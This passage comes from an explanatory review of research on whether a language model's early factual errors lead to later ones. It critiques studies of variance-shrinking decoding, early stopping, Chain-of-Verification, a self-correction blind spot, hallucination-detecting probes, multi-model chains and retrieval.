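Here $\mu$ is the mean disagreement. The term with $\lambda$ makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement lies from the mean, and $\nu$ keeps the mean unchanged. The program set $\lambda$ to reduce the variance to a fixed fraction, such as half.

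The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% in all six models, including from 61% to 39% in OLMo 7B and from 46% to 12% in Llama 3.2 3B. The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the models didn't improve by saying less. Chakrabarti calls these results a ceiling, because the method needs a stronger model alongside and because he picked the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. For four of the six models, he had only 20 to 23 answers.

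He attributes the fall to the smaller variance, since the mean did not change. But the altered probabilities are calculated from the reference model's probabilities, so they could also bring in its knowledge. The three-word example can test whether keeping the mean fixed prevents the reference model's knowledge from being brought in. Reference A is from the earlier table, and reference B gives the same three words different probabilities. With either reference, the calculation halves the variance and keeps the mean the same.

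| Word | Model | Reference A | Changed with A | Reference B | Changed with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| botanist | 60% | 20% | 47.6% | 50% | 77.7% |
| painter | 30% | 30% | 50.8% | 5% | 20.9% |
| surveyor | 10% | 50% | 1.6% | 45% | 1.3% |

The mean disagreement is 0.50 with either reference, yet "botanist" becomes less likely with A and more likely with B. Only the reference model's probabilities differ, so they determine the direction of the change, and the reference model's knowledge still affects the result when the mean is fixed. The method doesn't simply choose the reference model's most likely word either, since the probability of the true word, "surveyor", falls almost to zero in both cases. It favours words on which the disagreement is close to average, and suppresses those that the model rates far higher than the reference does. In real answers, many of the suppressed words may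 be inventions to which the stronger model would give a low probability.

Using a reference model with no more factual knowledge than the model under test would help separate the two explanations. If unsupported claims still fell just as much, imported knowledge could not be the reason.

The program also stepped in repeatedly, at 16 to 48 tokens per answer, so it might have prevented many separate errors without breaking any chain between them. Chakrabarti compared shrinking the variance with increasing it, and increasing it brought little or no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models. That suggests that disturbing the text isn't enough on its own, although the software capped the increases and two different settings gave identical results.

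In a second test, which examined more directly whether one error leads to the next, Chakrabarti selected answers with two unsupported claims in a row and shrank the variance only between them. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, depending on the model and the setting. But he had selected only pairs whose second claim was false, so any change that led the model to write something else could only improve the result.

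His error counts give a rough idea of how much improvement to expect from chance. In Qwen3 8B's mixed answers, 50% of claims after an error were false. At that rate, regenerating the second claim without the intervention would remove about half of the errors, while the intervention removed 33% or 39%. For Qwen3 4B, regeneration alone would remove about 40%, and the intervention removed 50% or 52%. The selected answers may be harder than average, which would make chance improvement rarer. There were also only 15 to 31 claims per setting. A control group that regenerated the text after the gap without the intervention would have measured the chance improvement directly.

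### Hidden states under misleading text

Researchers can also look for drift by tracking the network's internal state as unhelpful text builds up. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They put text from GPT-4o before TruthfulQA questions and added more of it in each of 15 rounds. One version of the text was relevant but contained some subtle errors, and the other was irrelevant. They measured how far the network's final internal state was from its state when it saw the question alone, using one minus the cosine of the angle between the two.

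They report that internal drift and false answers rose together and levelled off after five to seven rounds. Their tables show a less regular pattern. With relevant text, the distance for Llama 3 8B was 0.19 after one round, 0.24 after three and 0.21 after 15. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, it fell from 0.15 to 0.12. Between 78% and 90% of answers were already counted as false after the first round of relevant text, which left little room for a rise.

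The paper also describes a point at which attention "locks" and errors become hard to correct. The main sign of this point is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the change in attention, settles at about 0.69 in every model. With natural logarithms, its maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. The calculation compares attention over a short question with attention over a much longer text, and treats attention at the positions missing from the question as almost zero. The divergence would therefore approach its maximum as the text grew, even if every added sentence were true.

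The answer scores may have a more basic problem. From the seventh round on, the reported similarity between the models' answers and the correct ones is 0.8228 for all six models with relevant text, and 0.8119 for all six with irrelevant text. Six different models would be unlikely to get identical scores from their own answers. The scoring may have included the added text, which was the same for all six. The study is therefore weak evidence that changes in internal states cause false answers.

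The models also did not write the misleading text themselves. To study self-conditioning in this way, Wei and colleagues would have to use each model's own fabrications and compare its internal states after them with its internal states after true text of the same length.

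## Ways to stop an error from spreading

Measurements of internal states don't establish why later claims go wrong, but trying to prevent the errors is another way to test the explanations. If errors spread through the prefix, removing or hiding an early error should make later text more accurate. If the model has simply run out of facts, changing the prefix in this way won't supply more, and the model can avoid further errors only by stopping, stating that it lacks the facts or looking them up. The table shows the results to expect from each cause alone.

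| Remedy | Errors spread through the prefix | The model has run out of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Replace an early error and continue | Fewer later errors | No change |
| Hide the draft while checking its claims | Better checks | No change |
| Look facts up | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |

### Stopping early

Spataru and colleagues tried to end Llama 2 70B's biographies before they became inaccurate. They had the model write three more biographies of the same person and measured how much each sentence of the original differed from its closest match in the new ones. They ended the text when this difference had grown by more than 30% since the first sentence. Precision rose from 44.6% to 70.2%, but the average number of claims fell from 43.9 to 9.7, and the biographies lost about two thirds of their true claims. The extra sampling and comparison took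 roughly six times as much computing. A rule that needed much less computing ended the text as soon as the end marker was among the ten most likely tokens. It reached the same precision but kept only 19% of the true claims.

Using the fact-checking results to cut each biography at its drift point, the split that best separates right claims from wrong ones, gives an upper limit on how well stopping early can work. After these cuts, 81.7% of the remaining claims were true, and 42% of all the true claims were kept. By subtraction, about a third of the discarded claims were true. So the model still had some facts left to state at the drift point, and its errors didn't make everything after them false.

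The gain may not extend beyond biographies. On 5,000 Wikipedia articles about varied subjects, a version of the consistency rule shortened the text by 17%. Two of the four measures of agreement with the real article fell slightly, and the other two rose slightly.

Stopping early removes late claims regardless of why they are false, so it can't help us choose between the explanations. Rewriting the prefix and continuing is more informative. Spataru and colleagues had the model write five versions of each sentence, kept the one that best matched the other biographies and let the model continue from there. Precision rose to 53.3%, while the number of claims per biography fell only to 40.2. That works out to about 21.4 true claims, up from 19.6, and 18.8 false ones, down from 24.3.

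The model could therefore state more facts than it normally did, though it may have recalled the extra ones less reliably. But picking the best of five sentences would raise precision even if no sentence influenced the next. To measure the effect of a cleaner prefix, the researchers would have to let the model write one more sentence after each kind of prefix, without picking the best of several versions.

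### Checking claims with the draft hidden

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had models write a draft, plan questions to test its claims, answer those questions, and then write a final version. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. The answer to a check question about her birthplace was Chicago, and the final list left her out.

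The check can fail if the draft is still in the prefix. In the joint version of the method, the model writes the questions and answers after the draft in one continuous text. When it reaches the question about Clinton, the prefix already lists her among people born in New York, which makes "New York" a more likely answer. If the model gives that answer, the error goes undetected because the answer matches the draft.

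Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore designed a two-step version, in which the model answers the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. Their factored version gives every question its own prompt, so a wrong answer to one can't influence the next. They also tried adding a cross-check to the factored version, in which the model checks whether each claim in the draft agrees with the independent answer.

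The table gives the results for biographies by Llama 65B. The last two columns are calculated from the averages, so they are approximate.

| Method | Claims | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored with cross-check | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The comparison between the joint and factored versions is the most relevant to self-conditioning. Hiding the draft and the other answers raised precision by 2.9 points, as we would expect if earlier text influences the checks. The cross-check, in which the model sees the draft again, added 7.7 points. Hiding the draft also seemed to help with lists of people born in a given city, with precision of 29% for the joint version and 36% for the two-step one. But that test had only 56 questions, and the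 final lists contained little more than one name each, so the difference could be chance.

These comparisons measure whether an error in the draft makes the model repeat it, not whether the error leads to new mistakes about other things. Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing for new mistakes when they removed old turns from the running-sum task, because the model then had new sums to work out.

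The cross-checking version removed about half the false claims and kept almost all the true ones. Shorter biographies probably explain little of this gain. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, precision rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

The model could have removed false claims without having learned the correct facts. Suppose a draft calls Ilse Varnholt a botanist, but the model answers "painter" when asked for her profession in a new prompt. Both answers are wrong, but they disagree, so the cross-check can drop the claim. Comparing independent answers can therefore make a model abstain about someone it has learned nothing about. It can't supply the missing fact, and on the rarest facts PerplexityAI, which searches the web, remained more accurate than Chain-of-Verification.

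In their tests, only about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that models know more than their long answers suggest, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. To name a politician born in Boston, the model has to get from a place to a person, whereas the check question includes the person's name. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recall a fact in one direction but not the other.

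The wording of the check also matters. On a harder set of lists, open questions led to a precision of 22%, compared with 19% for yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. In Zhang and colleagues' study of hallucination snowballing, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims. A habit of answering "no" could have inflated that figure, but if ChatGPT tended to agree, the figure is more impressive.

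### Correcting an error in its own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error in view and changed who appeared to have made it. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same wrong answer is the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui calls the relative loss of accuracy the self-correction blind spot:

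$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models without thinking, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Condition | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
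| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

These models could solve most of the problems, so missing knowledge doesn't explain why they didn't correct the errors in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the error stayed in the prefix.

The conditions differ in both the apparent author and the position in the conversation. A user's false statement calls for a reply, but a model's reply that ends "The answer is 3" is already complete, so the model can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. The success of "Wait" is consistent with either explanation, because the word also forces the model to keep writing.

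Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary chatbot training sets he examined, at least three quarters of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two sets written by thinking models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Thinking models had little or no blind spot, which may help explain why thinking protected Qwen3 in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task.

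A smaller test of factual errors had very different results. Tsui took two small models' own wrong answers to factual questions and presented them as the user's. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 4 of 76, and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 14 of 130. The models may have missed some errors or hesitated to contradict the user, but the most likely reason for most of these failures is that they didn't know the right answer. Prompting a model to reconsider can do little about such errors. If "Wait" follows "botanist" in Varnholt's biography, the model may just replace one wrong profession with another.

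An uncorrected error doesn't necessarily spread. In Tsui's maths problems, one such error is enough to make the final answer wrong, so the accuracy figures don't measure how many further errors it causes.

### Spotting inventions as the model writes them

A check during generation could catch an invented detail before later sentences build on it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at each token. Theirs multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. The model already computes these states to generate text, so the probe adds almost no computation.

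Preparing the training data is expensive because it involved having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of answers and label it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in passages based on Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The researchers also counted a detail as invented if Claude found too little information to judge it, so true details about obscure people could be mislabelled.

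The probe's AUROC on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B was 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the network as well raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a non-linear probe works better than a linear one like this.

If the scores of true and invented details follow bell curves of equal width, 0.87 means that a threshold that flags 10% of the true details would catch about 62% of the invented ones. In an answer with 40 true details and ten invented ones, the probe would flag about four true details and six invented ones.

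Chakrabarti built a detector that needs no labelled answers. It uses the disagreement between the model and a stronger reference model, which has to run alongside it. The detector's AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.71, though this was measured on single tokens instead of whole names.

Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text from other models. A network's internal state can therefore indicate that a detail looks invented even when another model wrote it. This qualifies Ortega and colleagues' account of self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. The word in the prefix is the same whether it was a guess or evidence, but the internal state may still carry some sign that it is doubtful. However, a probe can find such a sign even if the model doesn't use it.

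A detector's effect on later errors depends on what happens after it flags a detail. Obeso and colleagues had the system abstain when the risk was high, which should help under either explanation. A better test of self-conditioning would be to delete the flagged detail, let the model write something else, and compare the later claims with those in the original answer. Deleting some unflagged details as well would show how much any interruption changes the text. This test would bring in little outside knowledge because the probe reads only the model's own states, whereas Chakrabarti's intervention relied on a stronger model.

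### Passing the draft to other models

Developers can pass a model's answer to another model instead of asking the first to check itself. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first model answered a prompt, and each later model wrote an updated answer after receiving the prompt and all earlier answers.

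The researchers then followed claims from each answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them and weakened 19.4%, for a total of 54.6%. It kept 21.3% as hallucinations, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In the remaining 5.4%, it changed the meaning of a claim or introduced an error into a true one. Errors seem to shrink far more often than they grow, but the method makes these figures uncertain.

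To follow a claim from one answer to the next, a program converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pairs it with the claim in the next answer that has the most similar embedding. But two claims with similar embeddings can be about different facts. For example, the program might pair "Varnholt worked in Graz" with "Varnholt studied in Graz". If the first were false and the second true, the error would count as corrected, although the second model had only dropped it and stated a different fact.

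The hallucination score has a similar weakness, because it depends partly on how closely a claim's embedding matches a list of reference facts. A wrong birth year changes little in a sentence, so it may barely change the embedding. The score also doesn't measure the share of claims that are false. In the three-model chains, the first answers scored 0.42, although their factual accuracy was 79%. By the last answer, the score had fallen to 0.27, but accuracy had also fallen, to 77%.

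The order of the models explains part of the fall in the hallucination score. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B always wrote last in the main runs with chains of three, so the first and last answers came from different models. Jamshidi and colleagues also tested all six possible orders, which lets us compare the same model in both positions. GPT-5.3's answers scored 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it wrote last, but its accuracy was 79% in both positions. Reading other models' answers therefore seems to have lowered its hallucination score without making it more accurate, perhaps because it wrote more cautiously or used wording closer to the reference facts.

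The 7.3% is also a poor measure of how often errors spread. It counts claims that became worse, so it misses a new falsehood built on an old one unless the program happened to pair the two. Jamshidi and colleagues planted errors in some runs, which could measure this, but they don't report those runs separately. The ten topics are also well known, so the later models probably knew enough to correct many of the mistakes, whereas a second model might know no more about Varnholt than the first.

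### Retrieval and training

Of these remedies, only looking facts up can supply a fact the model lacks, such as who Varnholt was. Spataru and colleagues let Llama 2 70B query Atlas, a smaller model that searches for documents, while writing a biography. With one question per biography, precision was 43.9%, slightly below the 44.6% without questions. With unlimited questions, it rose to 54.4%, but the biographies were less than half as long, and 54 of the 500 contained no facts. Stopping early produced biographies of similar length with a precision of about 65%.

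We can conclude little about retrieval in general from this result. Llama was given only one example of how to query Atlas. It sent queries at convenient points rather than where it lacked a fact, and it handled wrong answers from Atlas badly. In the biographies that improved most, it had looked up almost every fact. Jamshidi and colleagues had better results when they gave a single model retrieved documents before it wrote. Its factual accuracy was 80% in one comparison and 82% in the other, compared with 77% for chains of three models.

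Even when retrieval succeeds, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. If a search supplies the fact that Varnholt was a surveyor, it removes an error from the prefix and also gives the model new information. Later claims could improve for either reason. A fair comparison would be to let the model look up one fact, then count errors only in later claims that this fact doesn't help it get right.

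Studies of retrieval or training also need to report more than overall precision, because precision rises both when a model makes fewer first errors and when its errors spread less. In the two-state chain, if 10% of claims are false after a correct claim and 30% after an error, the long-run error rate is 12.5%. Training that stopped errors from spreading, so that the rate was 10% after any claim, would lower the overall rate to 10%. Training that halved the rate after a correct claim to 5%, but left it at 30% after an error, would lower the overall rate to 6.7%, even though errors would spread more, with each one raising the risk for the next claim by 25 percentage points instead of 20.

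Planting the same errors before and after training avoids this problem. Nam and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, and found that training against planted answers helped little when models had made the mistakes themselves. Tsui's training examples had a broader effect, making the model better at correcting errors in maths problems even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. The model seems to have learned a habit of reconsidering, which it could apply to problems it could already solve. For a biography of Varnholt, it would need to learn to withdraw a doubtful claim without replacing it.
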